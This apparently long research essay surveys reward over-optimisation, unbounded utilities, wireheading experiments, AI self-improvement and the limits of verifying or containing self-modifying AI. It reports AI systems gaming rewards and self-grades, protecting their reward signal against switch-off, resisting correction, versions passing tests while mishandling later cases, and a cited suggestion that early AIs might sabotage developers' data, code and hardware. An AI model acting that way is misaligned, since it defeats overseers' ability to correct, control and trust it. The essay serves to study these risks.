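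Updating the proxy, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend, helps only temporarily in some of these experiments. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy that learned only numerical scores from an expert model failed within 200 training steps. Each update realigned it with the expert, but it failed again within another 200 steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments held up considerably better. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), also reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but with smaller gains each round.

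These experiments show that over-optimisation is common and sometimes severe. The harm they found was worse answers to medical or legal questions, which is far less serious than a system escaping control. The researchers could also detect the over-optimisation because they had a more reliable measure than the one they trained on. Developers will not have such a measure if their systems take on work that no available judge can assess.

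### The argument for a principled limit

Maier and colleagues combine results like these into a chain of reasoning that ends with a limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI.

They begin with the common belief that a trained model satisfies the objective its developers chose. They call this the objective satisfaction assumption and give three reasons why it fails. A network of finite size cannot represent the ideal solution exactly (approximation error). It learns from only a sample of the world's data (estimation error). Training stops short of the best network available (optimisation error). Estimation error has the most serious consequences because it changes what the model learns to aim for. A vision model that has seen insects mostly on leaves may learn to look for leaves and then miss an insect on an unusual background.

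They also argue that the objective fails to capture what the developers intend. People's preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many cases open, whereas a training algorithm needs an explicit function. Learning the function from human feedback does not solve this problem, because a reward model is also a trained network and has the same three errors.

Their third claim is that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Developers would need to know the tail of the error, which requires a mathematical description of the true goal, and they don't have one. Maier and colleagues call the strong Goodhart regime a "plausible default" because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy does not constrain.

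A manufacturer who optimises most products too far can notice the mistake and reverse it. Maier and colleagues doubt that this would work for capable agents, because such agents would have reason to preserve themselves and resist correction (the argument from instrumental convergence). The mistake might then be permanent, so they want the limit on optimisation to leave a safety margin.

### Does ignorance justify a limit?

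The claims about training and specification are hard to dispute, but they establish only that some error exists. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a counterexample to the idea that any error becomes harmful. A proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount is always wrong, but it still ranks the answers perfectly, so selecting the highest scorers does no damage. The same paper reports an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), which found that as optimisation increases, true quality may improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

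Maier and colleagues' argument that error leads to disaster works only if the errors are of a harmful kind, and not knowing what kind they are is no evidence that they are harmful. The point about free dimensions is some evidence, but the true goal can also vary along many dimensions. When the error and the true goal are independent, the outcome depends on which has the heavier-tailed distribution.

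Direct measurements of reward-model error are scarce. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They also prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the model it started from, even if training penalises it for moving away from that model. They warn that future sources of reward may well have heavy tails, since such distributions are common in the real world. Light tails do not guarantee safety either, because errors can still favour particular bad habits, such as padding an answer with citations. This probably happened in the medical, science and legal experiments, since independent, light-tailed errors would not have made quality fall as it did.

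The argument is stronger as a case for caution. If optimising too far might do irreversible harm, and stopping early would only make the system somewhat less useful, developers can have good reason to stop early even if they think such harm is fairly unlikely. But this conclusion depends on how likely the harm is and how much usefulness a limit would remove, and Maier and colleagues don't estimate either.

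They also don't show where the limit should lie. If developers can't locate the breaking point, they can't tell whether they have stopped far enough before it or already passed it. In the table of paperclip plans, the best threshold is near 4 if the errors are heavy-tailed, but if the errors are normally distributed, the company shouldn't stop at any threshold.

### A rule for stopping in time

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) show in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that if developers know a limit on how far the proxy can differ from the true goal, they can stop optimising before performance on that goal gets worse, even without a full description of it.

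Their method treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in this space. As long as training moves straight towards higher proxy reward and the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true reward rises too. Eventually the path hits a face and has to slide along it, which may lower the true reward. The paperclip agent, for instance, might first raise its count by running the machine faster, which also helps the customer. Once the machine is at full speed, the agent may be able to raise the count further only by making flimsier paperclips.

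If the developers are sure that the angle is at most θ, the rule is to stop as soon as

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (steepest possible rate of gain)

For θ = 30°, sin θ is 0.5, so training stops once the proxy reward increases at less than half its steepest possible rate. Until then, every true reward within 30° of the proxy is still increasing, but further training would start to lower at least one of them.

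Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, but never fell when the rule was used. However, stopping early gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This loss occurs because the rule is designed for the worst possible true reward within the angle, while most of the other possible rewards would have kept rising.

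The guarantee also depends entirely on θ. If the real angle is larger than the developers believe, the result can be as bad as training with no rule. Maier and colleagues could reply that nobody can measure the angle to a goal that nobody can write down. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements of the system's behaviour, which requires people to recognise good behaviour without having to define it. This seems feasible for a grid world or a medical answer, but much less so for a general AI acting in unfamiliar circumstances, where a wrong estimate would do the most harm. The rule is also difficult to apply to large systems, because developers can only estimate how often a policy takes each action in each state, and these estimates may be noisy and take a lot of work to produce.

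For language models, Aouad and colleagues offer a different guide, based on how much preference data the proxy has learned from. They prove that, in a simplified setting, the best achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√ min(log N, K)

where N is the number of comparisons between pairs of answers in the data and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. Allowing K to grow beyond about log N brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. A thousandfold increase in data, from 1,000 comparisons to a million, only doubles log N, so it justifies about twice the divergence and improves the gain by a factor of about 1.4. The formula fitted their experiments closely, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation. In those experiments a model with 70 billion parameters played the part of the human judge, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from its choices.

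So developers can sometimes estimate in advance how far to optimise, which weakens the claim that the breaking point can't be predicted. But Aouad and colleagues assume that the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution and that the comparisons reflect it, apart from random noise. Their formula therefore accounts for errors caused by too little data, but not for a judge who is consistently wrong about what people want.

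### Could a model show that over-optimisation leads to extinction?

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) define the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" as the hypothesis that pursuing almost any specified goal to the extreme would wipe out humanity. They take no position on whether it is true, but ask what a formal model would have to contain to test the usual argument for it. That argument holds that people cannot specify their values perfectly, that an agent with a misspecified goal has reason to take the world apart for resources, that people need that world to survive, and that a sufficiently powerful agent could get round any restriction.

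A model could test this argument only if it did not treat "human" or "harm" as ready-made labels, because the argument depends on how hard such things are to define. The agent would have to be able to dismantle almost anything, and extinction would have to be a possible outcome. The agent would also need some way around its restrictions, such as people to manipulate, the ability to copy itself, or physical effects its designers don't know about. But a rigorous proof would require experts to work out the agent's near-optimal strategy, and each of these features makes that harder. Nobody could solve a perfect simulation of the real world, which would have all the features, and a decision problem small enough to solve lacks most of them.

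Experiments are not an easy substitute, since they might require building the systems that people fear. Kovarik and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that current scientific methods cannot detect the danger, if it exists.

By the standard of Kovarik and colleagues, the models of Goodhart's law are weak evidence for or against extinction. The equation M = G + ξ reduces everything people value to one number per plan, and the recommender model reduces it to four. So neither a theorem about heavy tails nor a benign result for normal errors can show whether over-optimisation would kill everyone. Kovarik and colleagues allow that splitting the problem into parts simple enough to study separately could still bring progress. They also stress that their hypothesis is about unlimited optimisation, which may never be achievable, and that it doesn't estimate how much optimisation would be too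 much.

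## Does an unbounded maximiser undermine itself?

The arguments so far assume that an unbounded maximiser can rank its options, pursue its goal and get better at pursuing it, as its definition requires. Critics have questioned all three abilities. If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of an option may be undefined. An agent that maximises reward may seize the source of the reward and stop doing its task. An agent that can improve itself may choose not to, in case the improved version has different goals. If unlimited maximisation defeats itself in one of these ways, it may be less of a threat than it seems.

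### A gamble with no price

In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, the prize is 2<sup>n</sup> paperclips. The probability of that result is 2<sup>−n</sup>, so the expected prize is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum grows without end, so an agent that values every paperclip equally would give up any number of paperclips to play once, even though half the time it would win only two.

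Suppose that prizes above 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) count as 2<sup>20</sup>. The first 20 terms still add 1 each. The longer runs have a combined probability of 2<sup>−20</sup> and each counts as 2<sup>20</sup>, so together they add 1 more, making the gamble worth 21 paperclips.

Russell and Isaacs (2020) explain in *Infinite Prospects* why calling the uncapped gamble "infinitely valuable" does not help. Their example is Lin, who values every dollar equally. For her, a version of the gamble that pays nothing after toss n is worth exactly n dollars. The full gamble is better than every such version, so it is worth more than any finite sum. But it always pays a finite sum, so Lin would lose by swapping something worth more than every finite sum for a ticket to the gamble. So no possible prize is worth exactly as much as the ticket.

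Lin can also lose money for certain. A stranger offers to swap her ticket for one based on a different coin, plus $100. The trip to make the swap costs $50, which the $100 more than covers, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. She values her own unresolved ticket at more than $116, so she refuses the swap and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same after any other result, since every result is finite. In a variant, she foresees a similar change of mind and pays $50 to avoid learning what her own ticket has won.

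Lin's preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if one option is at least as good as another whatever the answer to some question, and better for some answers, it should be better overall, even when the question has infinitely many possible answers. Some philosophers deny that a rational person's choices must fit together over time. Russell and Isaacs reply that this objection would equally undermine the argument for the version with finitely many answers, which is central to standard decision theory. Their principle rules out gambles like Lin's, which are not equal in value to any possible outcome. It allows outcomes of infinite value, and Russell and Isaacs do not conclude that utility needs a finite cap.

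*Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (Christiano, 2022) derives a contradiction without assuming a utility function. It assumes that there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last, and that improving every part of a lottery improves the lottery. Suppose a lottery pays 0 paperclips with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, 9 with probability 1/16, and so on. Suppose each prize is then replaced with a fair coin toss between nothing and the next prize up. The 0 becomes an even chance of 1, the 1 becomes an even chance of 3, and the 3 becomes an even chance of 9. Each replacement is an improvement for an agent that values every paperclip equally, so the agent must prefer the new lottery. But the new lottery pays 0 with probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on, which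 makes it identical to the original.

Unlimited losses make matters worse. Suppose a lottery gains 1 with probability 1/2, loses 3 with probability 1/4, gains 9 with probability 1/8, loses 27 with probability 1/16, and so on. The terms of the expected value are +0.5, −0.75, +1.125, −1.69 and so on. If the agent adds them in pairs from the start, every pair is negative. If it sets the first term aside and pairs the rest, the first term and every pair are positive. Whether the lottery comes out better or worse than nothing therefore depends on how the agent groups the terms.

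### Do real agents face such gambles?

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves that, for one kind of ideal reasoner, every choice has the same problem as a St Petersburg gamble, so avoiding such gambles would not help. This reasoner gives some probability to every hypothesis about its environment that a computer program can express. The proof assumes that each probability stays above a positive, computable minimum, which might, for example, halve with each extra bit of program length.

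Short programs can produce enormous numbers. The largest output among the first x programs grows faster, as x increases, than any function a computer can calculate. So if the utility function is computable and unbounded, infinitely many hypotheses have utilities large enough to outweigh their small probabilities. Each contributes at least 1 in absolute value to the expected utility sum, so the sum does not converge. The sum always converges when the utility function is bounded, so a computable utility function gives this agent well-defined expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

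*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and compares whole policies. If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined, so the agent cannot use it to choose between them. The result assumes that utility depends only on the agent's perceptions, as if a person cared about their perception of their family and not about the family itself. De Blanc calls this perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in the paper. The problem could be avoided by dropping that assumption, using a utility function that no computer can calculate, or excluding some computable environments. He suggests that the simplest solution may be to bound the utility function.

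Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment that raises the same difficulty with a single offer. A stranger asks the paperclip agent for its 1,000 paperclips and promises to use unknown physics to give it 10<sup>100</sup> in return. If the agent gives this story a probability of 10<sup>−50</sup>, it expects 10<sup>50</sup> paperclips from accepting, so it hands over the 1,000. Greater scepticism protects the agent only if the probability falls as fast as the promised number grows, and the stranger can name a far larger number by adding a few symbols.

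Some commenters on Christiano's post suggest that a good reasoner would consider a payoff less likely the larger it is. Christiano doubts that this works when utility measures the value of whole universes. A universe in which one decision affects a vast number of people could just as well contain a vast number of people making similar, ordinary decisions, so the stakes would be huge either way.

Unbounded utility is consistent in some settings. Wakker's (1993) *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* extended the classical theories of expected utility to unbounded functions, covering gambles that follow a normal distribution or any other distribution with a finite average. A commenter on Christiano's post similarly says that unbounded utilities seem acceptable as long as extreme outcomes are unlikely enough, but adds that with de Blanc's kind of probabilities,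 the only computable functions that meet this condition seem to be bounded ones.

No physical machine can consider every computable hypothesis. A real agent would examine a limited number of outcomes and perhaps round tiny probabilities to zero, so it would always get an answer, but the answer would depend on the cut-off. The St Petersburg gamble is worth 19 paperclips if the agent ignores results less likely than one in a million, and 29 if the cut-off is one in a billion. Such an agent might behave erratically or bet everything on an unlikely outcome, but the theorems are no reason to think it would be harmless.

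### What a bounded utility function costs

A bounded utility function avoids all these paradoxes. If no outcome scores above 1 or below 0, the stranger's promise can add at most 10<sup>−50</sup> to the agent's expected utility, which is less than the value of almost anything it might hand over. Christiano calls giving up unbounded utilities by far the easiest way out, but points out that people can't simply choose what they care about. The designers of an AI system may be able to choose what it cares about.

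*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses a story to illustrate the problem. You are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a 0.999² chance of 100 years. He keeps making offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by 0.1%. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years that works with a probability below 10<sup>−21</sup>, and you die that night.

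Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such prospects must have one of three unattractive features. On a reckless theory, it is worth giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of something vast. On a timid theory, a slight extra risk is sometimes not worth taking, no matter how much the payoff increases. The third kind of theory violates transitivity, the axiom that rules out circular preferences. For an agent that maximises expected utility, unbounded utility means recklessness and bounded utility means timidity. Every gamble in the story has only two outcomes, so excluding gambles with infinitely many outcomes does not remove the dilemma.

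To show why timidity is hard to accept, they start with a rescue plan that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Under a timid theory, this might be no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however large. Now suppose we change the plan so that, when it works, it saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people the other 1%. That seems much better. We can keep making such changes, each time saving ten times as many people in the usual case and one fewer in the rare one. After 1,000 changes, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving 10<sup>1003</sup> people and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, the final plan is better than the first, so the timid theory is wrong.

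Bounded utility can also make choices depend on distant things that the agent cannot affect. Suppose the paperclip agent's utility is N / (N + 1,000), where N is the number of paperclips in existence. The agent can make 1,000 paperclips for certain or take a 10% chance of making a million. If no paperclips exist yet, the certain option is worth 0.5 and the gamble about 0.1, so the agent chooses the certain option. If a million paperclips already exist in another galaxy, the certain option adds only about 0.000001 and the gamble about 0.00005, so it gambles. Beckstead and Thomas object to the moral equivalent, arguing that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty could not be trivial just because many good things happened long ago in remote galaxies.

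These drawbacks are serious for a theory of what is valuable, or for an AI meant to act on everything people care about, but they matter much less for an agent with one order to fill. The paperclip company wants its agent to be indifferent to a tiny chance of a trillion paperclips, and it can define utility by what is in its own warehouse. A cap on utility therefore suits limited tasks, although it does not stop the agent from using extreme means to complete them.

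### Seizing the reward signal

In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in the reward centres of rats' brains and let the rats press a lever for a pulse of current. The rats pressed without rest and would even cross an electrified grid to reach the lever. Researchers now call it "wireheading" when any agent triggers its reward directly instead of doing what the reward is for. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach's "Lebowski theorem", jokingly named after the idle hero of a film, holds that a superintelligent AI will not bother with any task harder than hacking its own reward function. On this view, a reward-maximising AI would hack its own reward long before it took over the world.

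Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, describes an early example, Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s and that could rewrite its own rules for judging success. One night it changed them to rate making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and then met the new standard by doing nothing. In another run, a rule earned a high rating by listing itself among the rules that had proposed successful ones. To prevent this, Lenat put the code for judging success where Eurisko could not change it. Yampolskiy expects such barriers to work for early systems but to fail against a superintelligent one.

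Whether Bach's joke applies depends on what the agent maximises. An agent that values its reward signal has good reason to edit it, but one that values paperclips themselves gains nothing by editing its paperclip counter, because the edit produces no paperclips. Yampolskiy cites work by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who found that a reinforcement-learning agent would readily use a device to alter its own observations, since its reward is one of them.

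Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reply that an agent in control of its reward would still have an incentive to protect the reward signal from people. Suppose the agent has fixed its reward at the maximum of 1 a day. If there is a 1% chance each day that someone will switch it off, its expected total reward is 100. Reducing the risk to 0.1% raises this to 1,000. Yampolskiy also lists the danger that a system will subdue or kill people to remove anything that might reduce its reward.

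The more the agent values the future, the stronger this incentive is. If each day's reward counts half as much as the previous day's, the same reduction in risk raises the total by less than 1%, so a short-sighted wirehead might be fairly harmless. But limiting the size of the reward does not remove the danger, because the incentive arises in the example even though the signal never exceeds 1.

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested whether training produces wireheading when wireheading is easy. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds. In the control condition, the reward came from an external measure of the answer. In the second, the model also graded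 its own answer, but its grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

When self-grades determined the reward for summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Self-grades exceeded true scores by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. On film reviews, the gap was about 0.20 when self-grades determined the reward and close to zero or negative when they did not. Mistral reached an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while still inflating its grades, so wireheading did not always displace the task.

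Africa and Ting also prove that wireheading is the best policy whenever the agent can always obtain the maximum reward by manipulation and always expects less without it. The proof assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so bounding the reward does not prevent wireheading. Their experiment supports the first half of Bach's claim, that optimisation for reward will exploit an easy shortcut. It does not test whether the agent then becomes passive, because the models only had to write down a high number and no one tried to take the reward away.

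### Would an AI refuse to improve itself?

Self-improvement is on most lists of things that would help an agent with almost any goal. The law professor Peter Salib disputes this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), arguing that a more capable AI threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons that it threatens people.

Copying the original goal into the successor may not be enough. If the first system gets credit only for paperclips it makes itself, a successor with the same rule will compete with it. Even if both systems share a reward function, training can give them goals that differ from the one the function describes. In Salib's example, the first AI earned its rewards by bending metal into paperclips and came to value bending. Its successor finds that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but by the first AI's values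 it wastes metal.

Salib then asks in what order an AI would gain three abilities: recognising this risk, improving itself, and ensuring that an improved system shares its goals. He thinks recognising the risk is easiest, since most people can follow the argument, and ensuring shared goals is hardest. An AI would therefore understand the danger before it could cause or prevent it. He predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI systems reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

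An obvious reply is that an AI could improve in many ways without changing its goals, such as by running on faster hardware or making exact copies of itself. Salib answers that copies may compete if each values only its own output, that large groups of agents often behave in ways their members do not intend, and that thinking much faster might change an agent's priorities. He also expects that people would notice an AI building a chip factory. These answers are weaker for an agent that values paperclips no matter who makes them, because its copies would all share the same goal. An AI could also rent more computers, which attracts less attention than building a factory.

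An AI could also modify itself gradually instead of building a separate successor. In a forum comment, petersalib replies that the modified system may still lose the old goals, and would then have no reason to restore them. He doubts that the AI could predict the change and stop in time unless it could read its own goals from its internal parameters. An AI that could prove its goals would survive would not have this reason to avoid modifying itself.

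An AI that recognises that improving itself could change its goal may still decide to take the risk. Suppose an AI expects to make a million paperclips as it is, while an improved version would make 100 million if it kept the goal and none if it did not. An agent that values every paperclip equally will improve itself if the chance of keeping the goal is above 1%. An agent that gains nothing from paperclips beyond the first million will refuse unless success is certain. Salib's argument therefore works best for agents with limited goals, and an unbounded maximiser is the least likely to be deterred.

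The argument also covers only systems that choose whether to improve themselves. Salib accepts that people might build superhuman systems directly, or with narrow tools that have no awareness of their own goals. A single AI that misjudged the risk could also improve itself while all the others held back. Salib suggests that the first few capable systems might cooperate to prevent this, and might also stop human developers by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their code and damaging their hardware.

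## Can a general system that keeps learning and rewriting itself be shown to stay safe?

Salib's AI avoids improving itself because it cannot tell whether the improved version would keep its goals. People who run a self-modifying AI have the same problem. Suppose the paperclip agent has behaved well for a year and now proposes to replace its own planning code. The company would like proof that the new version and every later one will behave well too. Some researchers argue that such a proof is impossible for a general AI, and that lasting safety therefore requires a limit on self-modification. Others expect an AI's values to drift through learning or something like natural selection, regardless of what anyone proves.

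### Why no checker can judge every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as never giving a negative answer. No algorithm can examine an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether it has such a property. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which is easy to check.

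In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply this reasoning to harm. Suppose a perfect harm checker exists. Take any program T, and write a larger program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The larger program does harm only if T stops, so the checker could tell whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible. For example, T could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. A perfect harm checker would then have to settle whether such a number exists, which mathematicians have wondered about since the 18th century.

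Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and can take at least one harmful action. They define containment as stopping the machine whenever it would do harm and letting it act otherwise. No algorithm can do this in every case, because none can always tell whether the machine would do harm.

The proof depends on the requirement to let the machine act whenever its plan is harmless. Without that requirement, the company could use a cautious checker that approves only the plans it can prove harmless. No theorem rules out such a checker, but it would also block many harmless plans and might not approve enough to be useful. The proof also relies on the assumption about harmful actions, so it does not apply to an agent with no way to cause harm.

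Even in a programming language that can express every possible computation, some programs are also easy to verify, such as one that prints "yes" and stops. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that they have ruled out only a single algorithm that works in all cases, and conclude that people would have to tolerate some rate of error, however small. They doubt that existing verification methods would help, because these work for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas a superintelligence would take the state of the world as its input. This practical objection is serious, but it does not follow from the theorem.

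*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys dozens of such theorems and reaches the similarly limited conclusion that results of this logical kind rule out 100% guarantees. Its table lists the uncontrollability of AI as proved only "under degenerate conditions".

### Machines that always stop

If the trouble comes from programs that might run forever, developers could build only programs that stop, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They agree that nobody can check an arbitrary AI, but point out that developers can start from components with proven properties and combine them in ways that preserve those properties.

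A standard neural network performs a fixed number of simple steps, so it always stops. If its input has L bits, a checker could in principle run it on all 2<sup>L</sup> possible inputs and pass each output to a "judge", a function that returns true if the output is acceptable. In practice, even a 100-byte input (800 bits) has more than 10<sup>240</sup> possible values, which is too many to check. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge while the system is in use and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless default, such as doing nothing.

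Agents complicate this scheme because they run a network repeatedly, feeding the results of each action back in, and this loop may never stop even though each run does. Melo and colleagues would add a counter or some other mechanism that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest penalising the agent for running too long, by more than any reward it could earn. They would keep the number of final states small, perhaps 32, so that specialists could examine each one.

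This answers the objection from the halting problem, but Melo and colleagues acknowledge that stopping only makes a system's alignment decidable and does not ensure it. The paperclip agent could stop on Friday, as required, after ordering wire from a supplier that dumps acid in a river. To prevent this, the judge would have to detect that an ordinary-looking purchase order leads to pollution. Melo and colleagues assume that someone can supply a suitable judge, and call defining it the main practical difficulty.

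Their explanation of the impossibility proof also suggests another use for limits. In it, an AI contains a copy of its checker, runs the copy on its own code and misbehaves if the verdict is "safe". The AI needs at least as much computing capacity as the checker to do this, so a checker with far more capacity would not face this trick, although it might fail for other reasons.

### Does safety survive the next rewrite?

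Gumbau Mezquita replies that a self-modifying AI may turn into a different machine, so a safety guarantee would have to cover every finite machine it could become. He cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. A checker can therefore determine by exhaustive search whether any given finite machine is safe, but none can do so for finite machines of every size.

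This reply depends on the AI being able to acquire ever more hardware. If it must stay on one computer with a fixed amount of memory, all its future versions are among that computer's finitely many states. Trakhtenbrot's theorem then does not apply, and an exhaustive search could in principle cover every rewrite the AI will ever make. The search would be hopeless in practice, since even a kilobyte of memory has more than 10<sup>2,400</sup> possible states.

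Gumbau Mezquita's main result is about self-modification, which he represents as a rule that turns each program into its successor. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. He proves this by applying Rice's theorem to this property. From this he concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after its next change. He says that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be given lasting certification.

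The theorem is sound, but neither conclusion follows from it as stated. In his own example, a program counts as safe if it answers every question. Its successor keeps the current answer to question 0 and never answers any other. Every safe program therefore has an unsafe successor, so if we know that a program is safe, we can predict that its successor won't be. In this example, no algorithm can decide whether the original program was safe.

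Other rewriting rules do support his first conclusion. Under one such rule, the successor searches for a question to which the current program answers 0, and answers nothing until it finds one. Suppose the current program answers 0 to question n if some other program T stops within n steps, and 1 otherwise. It always gives an answer, so it is safe. Its successor is safe only if T eventually stops, which no general method can determine. Whether safety is predictable therefore depends on how the system rewrites itself.

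The second conclusion has a simple counterexample. Suppose each rewrite adds 1 to every answer, except that a program which answers 0 to question 0 turns into one that never answers. This rule meets all the conditions of the theorem. If the first program answers 1 to every question, its successor answers 2, the next answers 3, and so on. The behaviour never stops changing, yet a one-line proof shows that every version answers every question.

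Real systems are far more complicated, but developers could likewise restrict the rewrites enough to prove what stays true. The paperclip agent might be free to rewrite its planning code as long as every purchase passes through a separate program that blocks spending above $10,000 a week. The spending limit holds however the planner changes, provided the agent cannot alter or bypass that program. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a small fixed set of permitted changes can avoid his theorem, though the system loses some capacity for self-improvement. His result is therefore a reason to limit how a system may rewrite itself, which is less strict than requiring it to stop changing.

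### Is a system that stops changing no longer general?

Gumbau Mezquita claims that a system is no longer general once its behaviour stops changing. This follows from his definitions, because he reserves "general" for systems that can modify themselves without restriction. If "general" means only the range of fields a system can handle, the claim needs a separate argument.

A program can learn without changing in his sense. Russell and Subramanian define an agent as a function from past perceptions to the next action. That function can stay the same while the agent learns, because the history it responds to keeps growing. If a customer rejects a batch of brittle paperclips, the rejection becomes part of that history, and the agent can use softer wire next time with the same code.

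Even a self-modifying system can be described as one unchanging function from histories to actions. For example, a fixed program can store a second program as data, run it and edit it, and the function describes both programs together. Whether it counts as fixed or evolving therefore depends partly on where the observer draws the system's boundary.

This means a program can be both fixed and general, but it does not make verification easier. A certificate for a fixed program that learns must cover its response to every possible history, including everything it might learn. Freezing the code helps only if the code is simple enough to analyse or limits what the program can learn to do.

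### What tests and supervisors can add

Developers usually rely on tests rather than proof. Gumbau Mezquita argues that tests fail too when a system changes. He describes a series of versions of the agent in which inspectors test version t on orders 0 to t. Version t handles those orders correctly and mishandles every later one, so every version passes its tests despite being unsafe. He proves that a similar series exists for any checker that looks at a finite set of cases chosen by a known rule and approves a system that handles them all correctly.

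He does not claim that such a series is likely to arise by accident, since each version has to match the inspectors' schedule. Choosing the tests at random makes matching harder. If an agent mishandles 1% of orders, 1,000 random tests have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing the fault. But if it mishandles one order in a million, the same tests will miss the fault 99.9% of the time, and mishandling that one order could be disastrous. Random testing is poor at finding such rare faults whether or not the system rewrites itself.

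A separate weakness is that a new version could start work before the inspectors finish and act for a while without approval. The company can avoid this by making the agent wait after each rewrite, but that delays its work.

A second AI could also supervise the first. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a supervisor able to understand everything a general AI might do must itself be a general AI, and would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. Proof-carrying code, one of the methods he discusses, avoids this regress by requiring the AI to attach a formal proof of safety to each action. Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but a simple, fixed program can check it mechanically without understanding everything the AI might do. The drawback, as he notes, is that this approach would block safe actions whose proofs are too complicated.

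### Can an open-ended agent be only partly aligned?

An open-ended system keeps producing new behaviour or knowledge without a fixed end point. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) expects general AI systems to be open-ended. He describes a tension between "individuation", by which a system maintains its existence and identity, and "self-transcendence", by which it grows into forms that its earlier versions could not understand.

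Open-endedness makes control harder, because a system can teach its designers something new only if they cannot predict everything it will produce. But they can still be certain about some aspects of its output. Nobody can predict every move of a strong chess program, yet everyone can be sure that it will make only legal moves if a simple rule checks each one. An open-ended AI would be hard to bound in this way if designers could not say in advance which kinds of behaviour to forbid.

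Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues that complete control is impossible even in principle. He starts from animals, including humans, as the only existing examples of general intelligence. They learn throughout their lives, act on their own drives and respond to unforeseen situations. He divides the qualities people want from an AI into those that make it safe, such as obedience, honesty and transparency, and thirteen that make it effective, including autonomy, creativity, self-motivation and lifelong learning.

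According to Minai, even a robot waiter would need all thirteen, because without them it would make bad choices, freeze when something unexpected happened and keep asking for instructions. But an agent that can invent plans can also invent deceptive ones, and an agent that keeps learning may lose the values it started with. Designers must therefore give up some safety to get a useful agent. *General intelligence and the limits of assured alignment*, a short summary of a 2025 journal article, also describes divergence from human norms as a consequence of open-ended intelligence, not a design flaw.

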